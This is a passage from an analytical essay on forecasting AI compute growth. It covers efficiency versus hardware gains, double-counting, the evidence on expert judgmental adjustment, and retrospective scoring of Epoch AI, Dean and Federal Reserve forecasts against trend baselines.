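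The test says little about whether experiments drive efficiency, which is the assumption that matters here. Compute and time horizons both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, and efficiency that improved steadily for unrelated reasons would have produced the same pattern. (Combining the slope with past growth in time horizons also gives an efficiency estimate of 3.5 times a year, with a 95% interval of about 2 to 37.)

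Whitfill and colleagues also try a version in which researchers matter as well as experiments. Halving compute growth then cuts the growth of the time horizon by about 45%, instead of 50%. The difference is small because OpenAI's staff has grown only 1.6 times a year, so people contribute little to the growth of research inputs. AI agents could make the cut smaller. If the combined research effort of people and agents grew as fast as compute has, and kept growing at that rate when compute slowed, the same equations would give a cut of 34%.

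Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that AI researchers could largely make up for scarce compute. It considers a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve their own algorithms faster and faster without extra hardware, and starts from a formula that economists use for production:

*Y* = [½*K*^*ρ* + ½*L*^*ρ*]^(1/*ρ*)

*Y* is the pace of software progress, *K* is compute and *L* is research labour, all relative to today. The parameter *ρ* measures how easily labour can replace compute. When *ρ* is negative and compute stays fixed, even unlimited labour can't push progress beyond a ceiling of (½)^(1/*ρ*) times its present pace:

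| *ρ* | Fastest possible progress with today's compute |
|---|---|
| −1 | 2 times today's pace |
| −0.4 | 6 times |
| −0.2 | 32 times |
| −0.1 | 1,024 times |
| 0 | No limit |

Epoch AI had used a *ρ* of −0.4, a value from American manufacturing, to argue that compute would soon stop such an explosion. Forethought thinks −0.2 to 0 is more likely for AI research. Economists usually estimate *ρ* where the ratio of labour to capital varies by about a factor of two, and their data cover increases in the number of workers, but not workers becoming smarter or faster. More efficient algorithms also let researchers run more experiments on the same chips.

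Forethought's best historical argument is that algorithmic progress doesn't seem to have slowed, even though the world can run fewer experiments near the size of the largest training runs than it could ten years ago, because those runs have grown faster than the world's supply of compute. This is a fair point against the view that only very large experiments matter, but the range of 1 to 50 makes it doubtful that anyone can measure progress well enough to notice a slowdown. Forethought itself gives only a 10–40% chance that effective compute could increase 100,000-fold within a year without more hardware.

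The case is less extreme over the next two or three years, because hardware will keep growing, only more slowly. If growth in physical compute falls to 2.5 times a year, efficiency would have to improve 4.8 times a year instead of 3 to keep effective compute growing 12 times a year. METR's findings at Anthropic make that plausible. Progress there nearly doubled in speed without faster growth in training compute, and METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, though with great uncertainty. Whitfill and colleagues' model would not produce that much acceleration unless Anthropic also greatly increased its compute for experiments.

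Yet Anthropic has not been through a hardware slowdown. Its compute spending has been growing fourfold a year, according to Epoch AI, and AIs that do research need chips too. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that its median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October, at list prices. In a survey, the median researcher there said they would give up 30% of their team's compute to keep coding agents for three months. This suggests that agents can make up for a moderate loss of compute, at least in the opinion of researchers who like using them. A forecaster can't infer from it what would happen if compute stayed scarce for years.

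Until someone observes a slowdown, it makes sense to forecast effective compute growth under both assumptions, as 5.2 times a year if efficiency gains slow with hardware and 7.5 times if they don't. It also makes sense to allow some chance that AI research keeps growth at 12 times a year or more.

### Counting the same gain twice

Multiplying hardware growth by efficiency growth works only if each improvement is counted in just one of the two factors. OpenAI's data-centre power tripled in 2025, while its compute grew about fourfold because newer chips do more per watt. The simplest mistake is to start from the fourfold figure and add a further gain for better chips, which counts the chip improvements twice.

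A forecast that uses AI prices to measure algorithmic efficiency can count better chips twice. *The price of AI is crashing* (Tom's Hardware) reports an Epoch AI estimate, based on one science test, that the cost of getting a model to answer questions at a fixed standard has been falling 13-fold a year. Part of that fall comes from better chips, whose performance per dollar has risen 49% a year since 2023 (Epoch AI, 2026). If a company triples its budget over a year, it can answer 3 × 13, or 39, times as many questions. Multiplying 13 by the company's 4.5-fold growth in compute would give about 58, which is too high because that growth also includes the better chips. Neither 39 nor 58 measures training efficiency, because the price is for running a finished model.

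Chip design, number formats and serving software are harder to separate, as in the 4.6-fold growth in the world's capacity to run AI agents. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li bases this figure on an Epoch AI index of how many agent requests a chip could serve at once, assuming that each adds about 1,000 tokens to 262,000 already in memory. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* explains that the index accounts for support for lower-precision arithmetic as well as memory and networking. Nvidia's Blackwell chips supplied about 73% of this capacity in mid-2026 but only half of the peak computing speed.

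Compute capacity grew only 2.6 times over the same year, so hardware improvements that H100e doesn't capture account for a factor of 4.6 ÷ 2.6, or 1.8. Someone forecasting how many agents the world can run should include that factor. Multiplying the 4.6 by an efficiency gain of 3 would give 13.8, but the 4.6 may already include some of that gain. Suppose researchers find a way to run a model in 4-bit arithmetic without losing accuracy, and a new chip handles 4-bit numbers twice as fast as 8-bit ones. An efficiency study might count the doubling as a gain from the method, while the index counts it as a gain from the chip, so multiplying the two would count the same doubling twice.

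Software causes a similar overlap when a forecaster uses measured speeds. Long agent conversations fill a chip's fast memory, so serving software has to move some of the data to slower memory and back, as SemiAnalysis describes. A test of a complete system measures the chip and this software together. Epoch AI's index leaves software out, so a forecaster can add later software gains to it. However, the index describes potential capacity, and when Epoch AI checked it with the model Kimi K3, Nvidia's GB300 reached only about half the calculated speed.

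The safest procedure is to choose the physical measure first and then count only the efficiency gains that it leaves out. For training, this means combining growth in H100e with estimates of training efficiency, and counting any speed-up from new number formats in only one of them. For running agents, it means combining growth in inference capacity with gains from better software or smaller models, and leaving out gains from chip features that the capacity index already includes.

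The factor of 1.8 may not last either. In Epoch AI's calculations, moving from Nvidia's H200 to the GB300 multiplied inference capacity per chip by 8, but moving from the GB300 to the Rubin generation multiplies it by only about 2.2. Chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much inference capacity as those sold a year earlier, so new capacity was already growing more slowly than total capacity, which grew 4.6-fold.

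## What expert review adds, and where it goes wrong

Nearly every adjustment to the trend depends on judgment. Dean chose the factor of 1.2 by which he reduced growth in chip production, and Epoch AI chose which chips to assume for QTS Cedar Rapids. Forecasters often ask experts to review such choices, but "expert review" can mean any of three jobs. A reviewer may check facts about a project, such as whether a building has a roof. They may judge how likely the developer is to finish by a certain date. Or they may revise the final forecast.

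Fact-checking is the easiest part of expert review to justify, because a second person can confirm or refute what the reviewer finds. For example, the table behind Epoch AI's June 2026 analysis contains an entry called "TEST for cooling quantities" with the same dates and capacities as Google Omaha. The duplicate doesn't affect the record, but anyone adding up all the sites would count Omaha twice. Omissions can matter more than duplicates. Epoch AI fact-checked every known site that could take the record, but the resulting list left out the third building at Colossus 2.

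There is less evidence that experts are good at predicting when projects will be finished. Most of the projects that SynMax expected to be late were late, but few other reviewers publish estimates that anyone can score.

Researchers have mostly studied the last job, which is changing the final number. They call this judgmental adjustment, and their evidence comes mainly from companies that forecast sales of groceries, medicines and cleaning products.

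### What happened when planners changed sales forecasts

The best-known field study, *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009), covers more than 60,000 forecasts and outcomes from four companies. One made medicines, one made food, one made household cleaning products, and the fourth was a national retailer. At each company, software extrapolated past sales, and planners then adjusted some of the forecasts to allow for information the software didn't have, such as a coming promotion.

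The changes improved average accuracy at three of the four companies. Larger changes tended to help more than smaller ones, which often did harm, and downward changes were much more likely to help than upward ones. An earlier working paper on the same companies, by Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2006), in *Producing more efficient demand forecasts*, gives these figures for the manufacturers:

| | Upward changes | Downward changes |
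|---|---|---|
| Number of forecasts | 4,013 | 3,392 |
| Mean error before the change | 29.1% | 46.9% |
| Mean error after | 39.6% | 26.6% |
| Median error before | 20.2% | 20.7% |
| Median error after | 17.6% | 15.7% |
| Smaller changes in the right direction | 55% | 63% |
| Larger changes in the right direction | 74% | 79% |

Upward changes increased the mean error but reduced the median, so a minority of very bad ones raised the mean. Percentage errors also exaggerate the difference between upward and downward changes. A forecast of three times actual sales has an error of 200%, while a forecast of a third of actual sales has an error of 67%. Their log errors would be the same size. Downward changes still do better on the medians and on the share of changes in the right direction, which are less sensitive to this problem, but by much less than on the means.

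*Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* (Fildes and Goodwin, 2007) reports that the changes made by the manufacturers' planners reduced the mean error by 3.6 percentage points overall. A ban on upward changes would have raised the gain to about 9 points across all 7,405 changed forecasts, more than twice what the planners achieved. The paper's own figure of more than 20 points is the average gain on only the forecasts that planners lowered.

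Fildes and Goodwin think planners make large changes only when they have good evidence, because a big mistake attracts attention from senior managers. If so, making a poorly supported change bigger won't make it more accurate. Banning small changes may not help either. When Fildes and colleagues cancelled the smallest half of the changes in data they had set aside for testing, accuracy did not reliably improve. A statistical correction for the planners' past biases worked better. It cut the manufacturers' mean error on upward changes from 42.5% to 32.9%. The forecasts had an error of 32.3% before planners changed them, so by this measure the correction mostly removed error that the planners had added.

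At the retailer, upward changes raised the mean error from 32% to 65%. Fildes and Goodwin found that its planners often estimated how much stock would keep the shops from running out and called that number a sales forecast. Reviewers of compute forecasts can make the same mistake if one is thinking of IT power and another of facility power, or if one counts a campus as open when its first building starts up.

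Later work mostly confirms these results but suggests the benefits are smaller. Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets (2025), in *Forecast value added in demand planning*, reanalysed about 147,000 forecasts from six studies. Adjustment typically improved accuracy and bias for just over half of the products. Upward adjustments were again more likely to make forecasts worse, and large downward ones did best. There was only weak evidence that planners made good use of relevant information the software lacked. They seemed to respond to irrelevant cues instead.

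### What carries over to AI compute

Reviewers' ability to spot a trend break matters more here than their ability to improve an ordinary sales forecast, and there is reason to think they can sometimes spot one. *Judgment in macroeconomic output growth predictions* (2024) argues that models capture long-term tendencies, while people can observe recent shocks and judge their effects. Studies of economic forecasting cited by Fildes and colleagues found that experts improved statistical forecasts when they allowed for special events missing from the model. A review in *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) reports that experienced warehouse planners also did better than a statistical method on highly variable sales, though not on steady ones.

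A sales promotion is probably the closest equivalent to a data-centre opening, because the forecaster knows about it in advance but past sales don't reflect it. *Hierarchical Neural Additive Models for Interpretable Demand Forecasts* (2024) reviews research in which judgment improved forecasts of promotions, particularly when the model left them out. It also describes two case studies in which a structured method for estimating the effects of events beat both the statistical forecast and unaided adjustment. These results favour reviewers who estimate the effect of a specific event over those who feel that a forecast is too high.

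A forecaster can infer little about AI compute from the size of the gains. The planners were forecasting a week or a month ahead for hundreds of products, so they soon found out whether they were right. Someone forecasting the record site two years ahead may get one result in that time. A planner may also know about a promotion because a colleague is running it, while outsiders often have to guess which chips a data centre will use.

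The preference for downward changes is especially risky to apply to AI compute. The planners were often raising forecasts for products that their own colleagues were promoting. In AI compute the baseline already rises steeply, and experiments reviewed by Fildes and colleagues consistently find that people extrapolating a series by eye flatten its trend. A reviewer who lowers a forecast of 3.3-fold annual growth should have to name the obstacle that justifies the change, because they may just find such growth hard to believe.

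Dean's *Compute Forecast* includes a small upward adjustment, the kind that did worst in the sales data. The trend in chip efficiency implied that the average AI chip made in 2027 would be 2.2 times as efficient as an H100. Dean raised this to 2.4 because he expected AI companies to automate some chip design and produce more chips specialised for running models. The change is 9%, well within the uncertainty of the forecast. But he gives both numbers and his reason, so anyone can later check whether the adjustment helped.

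### What panels predicted

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", who have done exceptionally well in forecasting tournaments. In late 2025 it asked how much capacity the world's hyperscale data centres (those of at least 100 MW) would have at the end of 2030. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected 92 GW, up from 36 GW in 2024. Superforecasters expected 86 GW and the public 83 GW.

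The experts' median forecast implies growth of only 17% a year, or another 56 GW worldwide in six years. By November 2026, Cleanview had counted 58 GW under construction in the United States alone. Cleanview includes smaller sites, so the comparison isn't exact. But the experts' forecast will be far too low unless developers abandon much of that construction or most of it is at small sites.

The same panel looked less cautious about electricity. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median of 339 experts expected AI to use 7% of US electricity in 2030, up from about 1%. If total US consumption is then about 5,000 TWh a year, 7% is 350 TWh, or 40 GW on average. Huq (2025) reports a forecast by the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) and Epoch AI that US AI power demand could grow from 5 GW to more than 50 GW by 2030. If data centres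 use 60–80% of their capacity on average, 50 GW of capacity would draw 30–40 GW, so the panel's forecast was at or slightly above that level.

The panel's two median answers are hard to reconcile. American AI would need 50 to 67 GW of capacity to draw 40 GW on average. Adding that much would use most or all of the 56 GW that the panel expected hyperscale operators to add worldwide, leaving little for other countries or ordinary cloud computing. The medians come from separate surveys and may not reflect any one expert's view, but a reviewer who converted both to gigawatts would have noticed the problem.

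Specialist organisations have also had to raise their forecasts. *Data centers' share of US electricity seen doubling by 2030* (Marshall, 2026) reports that EPRI's 2026 estimate of data centres' share of US electricity in 2030, 9–17%, is about 60% higher than it anticipated two years earlier. A forum post, *Latest BloombergNEF US data center capacity forecast*, reports that BloombergNEF, an energy research company, has raised its forecast of US capacity in 2030 by 52% since December 2025, to 118 GW. Forecasters who use all the available information should revise downwards about as often as upwards. Two large increases during one boom don't prove that these organisations failed to use all the available information, but both are consistent with forecasting slower growth than a steep trend implied.

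Experts thus seem prone to trusting the opening dates of individual sites too much and expecting too little growth in the total. A reviewer who discounts both forecasts for optimism would improve the site forecast but probably make the forecast of the total worse.

Subject expertise may not make the final forecast much more accurate. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a forecasting tournament with 169 participants. According to its report *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate overall on the 38 questions with known answers by mid-2025. Those questions ranged from renewable energy to AI benchmarks, so the result is only suggestive for data centres. Still, it is a reason to use specialists mainly for facts, where their knowledge is hardest to replace.

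### How reviewers go wrong

Fildes and Goodwin point out that most construction projects take longer than planned, partly because people are naturally optimistic and partly because some bidders mislead clients to win contracts. Data-centre developers may also give optimistic dates to please customers and investors. A reviewer should therefore start with how late similar projects have been, such as those in SynMax's test, and ask why this project would be different.

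A single vivid project can push a reviewer's forecast too high or too low. The 1.4 GW Shackelford campus is only about 6% of the 22.6 GW that SynMax listed for 2026, but photographs of its empty plots could persuade a reviewer that American data-centre construction as a whole is in trouble.

People are also good at inventing explanations. Fildes and Goodwin retell how, one day in 2003, Bloomberg News attributed a rise in the price of US Treasury bonds to the capture of Saddam Hussein, then half an hour later attributed a fall to the same event. A reviewer could just as easily blame a power shortage for a five-month gap between record-setting sites, although gaps that long have occurred before while the trend was rising.

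Reviewers with a commercial stake often know the most, but their interests can bias their forecasts. In one multinational company, 92% of forecasters thought organisational politics influenced their forecasts, according to a 1994 study cited by Fildes and colleagues. In AI compute, a developer benefits from announcing early dates, while a company that sells warnings about delays benefits from finding them. Utilities' five-year spending plans have grown by 20% in a year, driven by forecasts of rising demand, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why data center growth forecasts are essential to mitigating their impact* (2026). A utility that earns a return on what it builds has little reason to question those forecasts. It makes sense to ask these reviewers for facts that others can verify, such as permits, delivery records and dated photographs, and to have someone else estimate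 the probabilities.

Several experts can also amount to one if they rely on the same source. Suppose *n* experts have errors of the same typical size, and the correlation between any two experts' errors is *ρ*. Averaging their forecasts is then as good as averaging this many independent ones:

effective number of experts = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *ρ*)

With a correlation of 0.8, ten experts are worth 1.2 independent ones, and no number of experts is worth more than 1.25.

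A correlation that high is plausible for data centres. Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, asked how powerful the largest planned US data centre would be in December 2026 "according to Epoch AI". The sensible way to answer is to look at Epoch AI's table, which listed Microsoft's Wisconsin site at 3,328 MW when the question opened. A hundred people who do that are predicting what Epoch AI will publish, and their agreement is almost no evidence of whether Microsoft will build the site. FRI's three groups may also have had a common source. Their forecasts of 83, 86 and 92 GW are all near the middle of the International Energy Agency's published range of 62–108 GW, even though the groups presumably knew very different amounts about data centres.

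Forecasters of AI compute are also a small community. Dean thanks six people in his forecast, including Konstantin Pilz, the lead author of *Trends in AI Supercomputers*. He also takes his trend in chip efficiency from Epoch AI and compares his estimates of companies' chip holdings with Epoch AI's. These are sensible choices, but Dean doesn't say in the acknowledgements what each person checked or whether they agreed with the result, so readers can't count the six names as independent endorsements. An engineer who installs substations might know less about AI and still add more, because their errors would have different causes from the forecasters'.

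### A review procedure with an example

A good procedure keeps the three jobs separate and leaves a record that someone can score. Suppose that on 1 December 2026 a forecaster wants to predict the record site's capacity on 1 July 2027. The site data in this example are real, but the reviewers are invented.

The forecaster first defines the quantity to forecast as the largest operating capacity at one site, in H100e, as Epoch AI reports it three months after the date being forecast. They then set the baseline, which should use all the records available to the reviewers so that the comparison is fair. For example, adding Colossus 2's records of June and November 2026 to the earlier nine and refitting the line raises the forecast for July 2027 from 2.9 to 3.1 million H100e.

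Next, one person checks the facts and sends all the reviewers the same short fact sheet, without suggesting what they should conclude. Colossus 2 is running 1.475 million H100e. Another 285 MW is still to come, which would bring the site to 1.8 million if it uses the chips Epoch AI assumes. No other known site is due to exceed that before July.

Four reviewers then send in estimates without seeing each other's. The log records each change from the baseline as a logarithm, so that 1.8 million is a change of ln(1.8 ÷ 3.1), or −0.54:

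| Reviewer | First estimate (million H100e) | Change from baseline | Reason | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.8 | −0.54 | Epoch AI's projection for Colossus 2 | 1.8 |
| B | 1.8 | −0.54 | The same projection | 1.8 |
| C | 1.5 | −0.73 | The last 285 MW will be late | 1.5 |
| D | 2.4 | −0.26 | Colossus 2 will install Rubin chips | 2.1 |

Written reasons make the discussion useful. D's estimate would need about 420 MW of Rubin chips, but the site has only 285 MW left, so D lowers it to 2.1 million. C has a reason to expect delay and nobody has evidence against it, so C keeps the same estimate. Without written reasons, the group might have pushed both estimates towards 1.8 million.

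The forecaster combines the estimates by averaging their logarithms, counting A and B once because they used the same projection. The result is (1.8 × 1.5 × 2.1)^(1/3), or about 1.8 million H100e. Counting A and B separately would hardly change that figure, but it would overstate the reviewers' certainty. The forecast's range should also reflect their disagreement. Murphy and colleagues found that differences between experts accounted for about half of the total variation in their panel's forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty accounted for the rest. A range that includes both sources of variation would be roughly 1.4 times as wide as a typical expert's own.

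Keeping a log takes little effort, but companies often fail to do it. In the survey by Fildes and Goodwin, 69% of companies claimed to record the reasons for their adjustments, yet none of the four companies they observed did so effectively. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (2026) shows how informative such a record can be. It estimates US data-centre electricity use in 2030 separately under different assumptions, so a reader can see which one to investigate first. The estimate is 664 TWh assuming more AI chips, and 782 TWh assuming that AI servers run harder and use more power when idle.

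When the outcome is known, the forecaster compares the reviewed forecast's log error with the baseline's. If the record is 1.8 million, the reviewed forecast has no error and the baseline's error is 0.54. If it is 2.6 million, the reviewed forecast's error is 0.37 and the baseline's is 0.18. The reviewed forecast is more accurate only if the record is below √(1.8 × 3.1), or about 2.4 million. The forecaster should write this threshold down before the outcome is known, so that nobody can choose a flattering one afterwards.

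They should also score the fact sheet on its own. In this example the reviewers settled on the sheet's projection, so if their central forecast beats the trend, the improvement will have come from the fact check, not from the reviewers' discussion.

A single success is weak evidence that expert review improves forecasts. Even if the reviewed forecast and the baseline were equally likely to be closer each time, the reviewed forecast would be closer in at least eight out of ten cases 5.5% of the time. Collecting ten independent results for the record site would take many years, because forecasts made a month apart mostly depend on the same few buildings. Reviewers would get feedback much sooner from forecasting when individual sites will open, since Epoch AI already tracks dozens of sites.

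## Whether adjusted forecasts of AI compute have been more accurate

A fair test needs two forecasts, one that allows for known plans and one that only extends the trend. The forecaster has to make both on the same date, from the same past data and for the same quantity. Each forecast then gets a log error:

log error = | ln(forecast ÷ outcome) |

An error of 0.10 means the forecast was about 10% off, and 0.69 means it was off by a factor of two. The adjustment helped if the baseline's error is larger than the adjusted forecast's.

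Forecasters rarely publish the unadjusted trend forecast alongside the adjusted one. For most forecasts, someone has to rebuild this baseline afterwards from the past figures the forecaster used. That person already knows the outcome and can choose among several reasonable trends, so a rebuilt baseline is weaker evidence than a published one.

### The world's stock of AI chips

Dean's April 2025 forecast for AI 2027, which assumed slower growth in chip production because of supply limits, predicted a world stock of 18 million H100e by the end of 2025. Epoch AI later estimated that about 20 million had been sold. The log error is 0.12, which is small for a quantity that tripled in a year.

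Dean published no baseline, but he gave past stocks of 4 million for the end of 2023 and 8.5 million for the end of 2024, which is growth by a factor of 2.1. Another year of growth at that rate would give 18.1 million, almost the same as the adjusted forecast.

Other baselines give different results. Epoch AI's later figures imply a stock of only 6.7 million at the end of 2024. A forecaster could also have used 2.5 times a year, the growth rate for leading supercomputers that *Trends in AI Supercomputers* reported in the same month as Dean's forecast:

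| Stock at the end of 2024 | Growth in 2025 | Trend forecast | Log error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.5 million | 2.1 times | 18.1 million | 0.11 |
| 8.5 million | 2.5 times | 21.3 million | 0.05 |
| 6.7 million | 2.1 times | 14.3 million | 0.34 |
| 6.7 million | 2.5 times | 16.8 million | 0.18 |

Dean's forecast was more accurate than two of these and less accurate than the other two. Nobody could have used the 6.7 million figure in April 2025, because Epoch AI calculated it later. The figure does show that two of Dean's errors partly cancelled. His starting estimate was about a quarter too high, but he expected factories to produce 11 million H100e in 2025, and they produced about 13.5 million.

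The score also depends on what counts as the outcome. Dean forecast the compute "available", and Epoch AI estimates that only 12–16 million H100e were operating by the end of 2025, which would make his forecast too high by 0.12 to 0.41. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* gave a total of "more than 15 million", possibly because it covered fewer months, and Dean's forecast would also look too high against that figure. Epoch AI's total is also only an estimate, so a difference of 0.01 between two forecasts isn't meaningful.

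Dean's forecast for power was much less accurate. He expected AI data centres to need 15 GW at the end of 2025, about half of Epoch AI's later estimate of 30 GW. Extending the trend in his figures for 2023 and 2024 gives 16 GW, which is only slightly closer. He had assumed 750 watts per H100e, including overheads. Even Nvidia's GB200 needs about 830 watts of IT power per H100e, and most of the chips in use were older and less efficient.

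Dean forecast a total of 40 million H100e for the end of 2026. About 12 million had been sold by mid-2025, and Epoch AI found that the total grew 2.6 times over the following year, which gives about 31 million by mid-2026. Sales in the first half of 2026 were about 11 million. If sales in the second half are no higher, the total will be 42 million at the end of the year. If they are 2.5 times sales in the second half of 2025, in line with recent growth, the total will be 51 million.

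Dean's past figures also provide a baseline for production. He thought production had grown from 2 million H100e in 2023 to 5 million in 2024. If it kept growing 2.5-fold each year, the stock would reach 21 million at the end of 2025 and 52 million at the end of 2026. The first figure was closer to the actual stock than Dean's 18 million, and the second will be closer than his 40 million if the stock ends 2026 above about 46 million. In that case, allowing for supply limits will have made the forecast worse in both years. However, this baseline relies on a single year's growth, and few forecasters would have trusted it at the time.

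### Three companies' plans

Dean's forecasts for individual companies are a more direct test of build-out information, because he based them on how much each company had said it would spend in 2025. Epoch AI has since estimated the stocks of three of these companies. For a simple baseline, each company's stock at the end of 2024 can grow by the same factor of 2.1 as Dean's world total:

| Company | Forecast from spending plans | Trend forecast | Epoch AI's estimate | Error of plans | Error of trend |
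|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 4.0 million | 3.8 million | 5 million | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| Meta | 2.7 million | 2.3 million | 2.3 million | 0.16 | 0.02 |
| xAI | 1.5 million | 0.43 million | 0.65 million | 0.84 | 0.42 |

The average error is 0.41 for the plans and 0.24 for the trend. Most of the difference comes from xAI, which had announced about $30 billion of spending on AI servers. Dean converted the whole amount into chips delivered by December. If he had removed a third of the planned purchases, as the Federal Reserve economists' abandonment rate suggests, the error for xAI would have fallen from 0.84 to 0.50. That is still worse than the trend. xAI built a site with more than a million H100e, but not until 2026.

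### The record site

The best test so far is Epoch AI's June 2026 analysis of record sites, because Epoch AI published a trend and a list of known sites together. Both can be scored at the start of each month since:

| Date | Actual record (million H100e) | Known sites | Error | Trend | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 July | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.22 |
| 1 August | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0 | 0.97 | 0.12 |
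| 1 September | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0 | 1.1 | 0.02 |
| 1 October | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0 | 1.2 | 0.08 |
| 1 November | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0 | 1.3 | 0.18 |
| 1 December | 1.475 | 1.1 | 0.29 | 1.4 | 0.02 |

The list has a lower average error than the trend, 0.05 against 0.11. It was also more accurate on 1 November, though the trend was closer a month later.

These six rows contain about two independent facts. Colossus 2 reached 1.1 million H100e roughly on schedule, and its third building started up earlier than expected. Epoch AI deserves little credit for predicting the first, because it published the list on 11 June and the site reached that capacity four days later.

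Older evidence would have helped with the second. On 20 May, Epoch AI wrote that xAI aimed to expand Colossus 2 to around 1.4 million H100e, but the June list stopped at 1.1 million. Omitting the target removed the most useful information about the build-out, although it is usually sensible to leave out a company's target until construction is well advanced.

Epoch AI had used the same figure of 1.4 million in November 2025, when it expected Colossus 2 to be the largest site of 2026. If the forecast was for the end of the year, its error is 0.05. Epoch AI published no trend with it, but a line through the five records up to that date gives 1.8 million for 1 December 2026, an error of 0.20. Growth of 2.5 times a year from the latest of those records gives 1.0 million, an error of 0.35. The forecast based on plans was therefore more accurate about a year ahead than either the short trend or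 the long one. This is the strongest result in favour of adjustment, although the baselines use Epoch AI's current estimates of the old records, which may have changed since the forecast.

The record for power gives the opposite result for December. In September 2026, Epoch AI expected New Carlisle to hold that record from October until late February, with 1,037 MW of IT power. The trend line through the six past records gives about 1,400 MW for 1 December. Colossus 2 had 1,246 MW by then, so the trend was closer, with an error of 0.12 compared with 0.18 for the list. The same early construction caused the list's error in both cases, so this hardly counts as a separate test.

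On current evidence, the record in July 2027 will most likely be 1.8 million H100e. The June trend and the June list would be equally wrong at that figure, so a small change at Colossus 2 could decide which method appears more accurate.

### Opening dates of individual sites

Epoch AI's June list also included dates for sites that were not expected to hold the record. Five of the largest had new capacity due before December:

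| Site | June forecast | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | 1.1 million H100e on 1 July | Reached on 15 June |
| New Carlisle | 820,000 on 21 June | Reached on 19 October |
| Meta Prometheus | 1.0 million on 1 October | By September, apparently expected on 30 October |
| Stargate Abilene | 1.0 million on 1 November | 1.02 million by late 2026 |
| QTS Cedar Rapids | 990,000 on 15 November | None operating on 23 October |

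A trend in past records can't predict when a particular building will open, so these dates have no true baseline. Log error also works poorly here. If QTS Cedar Rapids had no capacity on its due date, the formula would divide by zero and give an infinite error, even if the site opened a week later. It makes more sense to score how many days off each date was.

Comparing Epoch AI's June list with its September list gives a larger sample. In June, Epoch AI expected 12 additions at 11 sites before the September list came out. Eight of them have dates in the September list that are no more than three days later than in June. The other four had slipped by about five weeks at Prometheus, four months at New Carlisle and six months for each of the first two additions at Goodnight, a Google site in Texas.

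A third of the additions were therefore late, which is close to the share of projects that Sightline found late or rescheduled in 2025. The true share may be higher, because six of the 12 dates had not changed at all. Epoch AI probably had no newer evidence about those six buildings and left the old dates in place, since it's unlikely that all six opened exactly when it had predicted.

Sites can also open early. Google's New Albany site was due to expand on 18 December, but the September list dates the expansion to 16 August. The 12 additions slipped by about six weeks on average, so a forecaster who delayed every date by six weeks would have got the total about right but moved most of the individual dates further from those in the September list.

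### Investment in US data centres

Brandsaas and colleagues at the Federal Reserve forecast that US data-centre investment would rise from an annual rate of $180 billion in the last quarter of 2025 to $370 billion in the second quarter of 2026. Official statistics don't report this investment as a single figure, so the economists estimate it by adding spending on data-centre buildings to the amount by which spending on computers exceeds its 2015–2022 trend. Their model matched this measure well for the period before they published, but that doesn't show that its forecasts are accurate.

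As a rough check, Epoch AI estimates that investment in data centres, computing hardware and networking had reached 1.4% of US GDP by the first quarter of 2026, up from 0.7%. In an economy of about $31 trillion, 1.4% is around $430 billion a year, about $220 billion more than 0.7% would be. The increase is the better comparison because the economists also leave out computers that businesses would have bought anyway.

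The midpoint of their two forecasts for that quarter, on a log scale, is about $260 billion, which would make the error about 0.17. The two measures don't cover quite the same equipment, so this shows only that the forecast was roughly the right size. Checking the $370 billion for the second quarter requires official figures processed by the economists' own method.

The economists gave no baseline, and a good one is hard to build. By their figures, investment grew from an annual rate of $10 billion at the end of 2023 to $58 billion at the end of 2024. Continued growth at that pace would have taken it to about $800 billion by the second quarter of 2026. Growth at the rate they estimated for 2025 gives about $315 billion, but part of that estimate was a forecast. Almost any plausible outcome would favour their model over the first baseline. The model will have been more accurate than the second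 only if investment was above about $340 billion, so that comparison could be close even if investment were measured perfectly.

Over shorter periods the choice of method matters much less. According to *The Epoch Brief* (2026), Epoch AI projected in February that aggregate capital spending would be $155.1 billion in the first quarter. The actual figure was $156.1 billion, so the error was less than 1%. Applying the big cloud companies' usual 70% annual growth to the previous quarter's $140.6 billion gives about $161 billion, an error of 3%. Spending was easy to forecast with either method because companies can't change their construction budgets much within three months.

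### The slowdown that longer lead times should cause

In September 2025, Edelman and Ho predicted a slowdown. Their lead-time rule implies growth of about 2.0 times over the first year, compared with a baseline of 2.2 times a year if the trend continues.

In November 2026, Epoch AI reported that compute spending was tripling each year at OpenAI and quadrupling at Anthropic. If OpenAI's rate is used as the outcome, the trend has an error of 0.31 and the slowdown forecast 0.41. Edelman and Ho also estimated their figure of 2.2 from OpenAI's spending, so the comparison is reasonable. But the new rates are averages that include years before their prediction, so they could hide a recent slowdown.

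More recent spending shows no sign of a slowdown. OpenAI's reported cloud spending grew by a factor of 2.4 in 2025, and its president expected spending on compute to triple in 2026. Anthropic reportedly spent about $3 billion on compute in the first quarter of 2026, $6 billion in the second and nearly $10 billion in the third.

This increase in spending overstates the increase in compute, because rental prices rose by about 30% early in the year. Anthropic also agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2, possibly at a large premium. Much of that capacity already existed, so Anthropic did not have to wait for a new data centre, and its growth is weak evidence of how long construction takes. The lead-time argument could still hold for the industry as a whole, even if it fails for a company that can outbid others.

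There is better evidence against the rule's assumption that investors wait for returns. Epoch AI found that lenders arranged much of the debt for Anthropic's data centres and chips in early 2026, before the company's revenue spiked.

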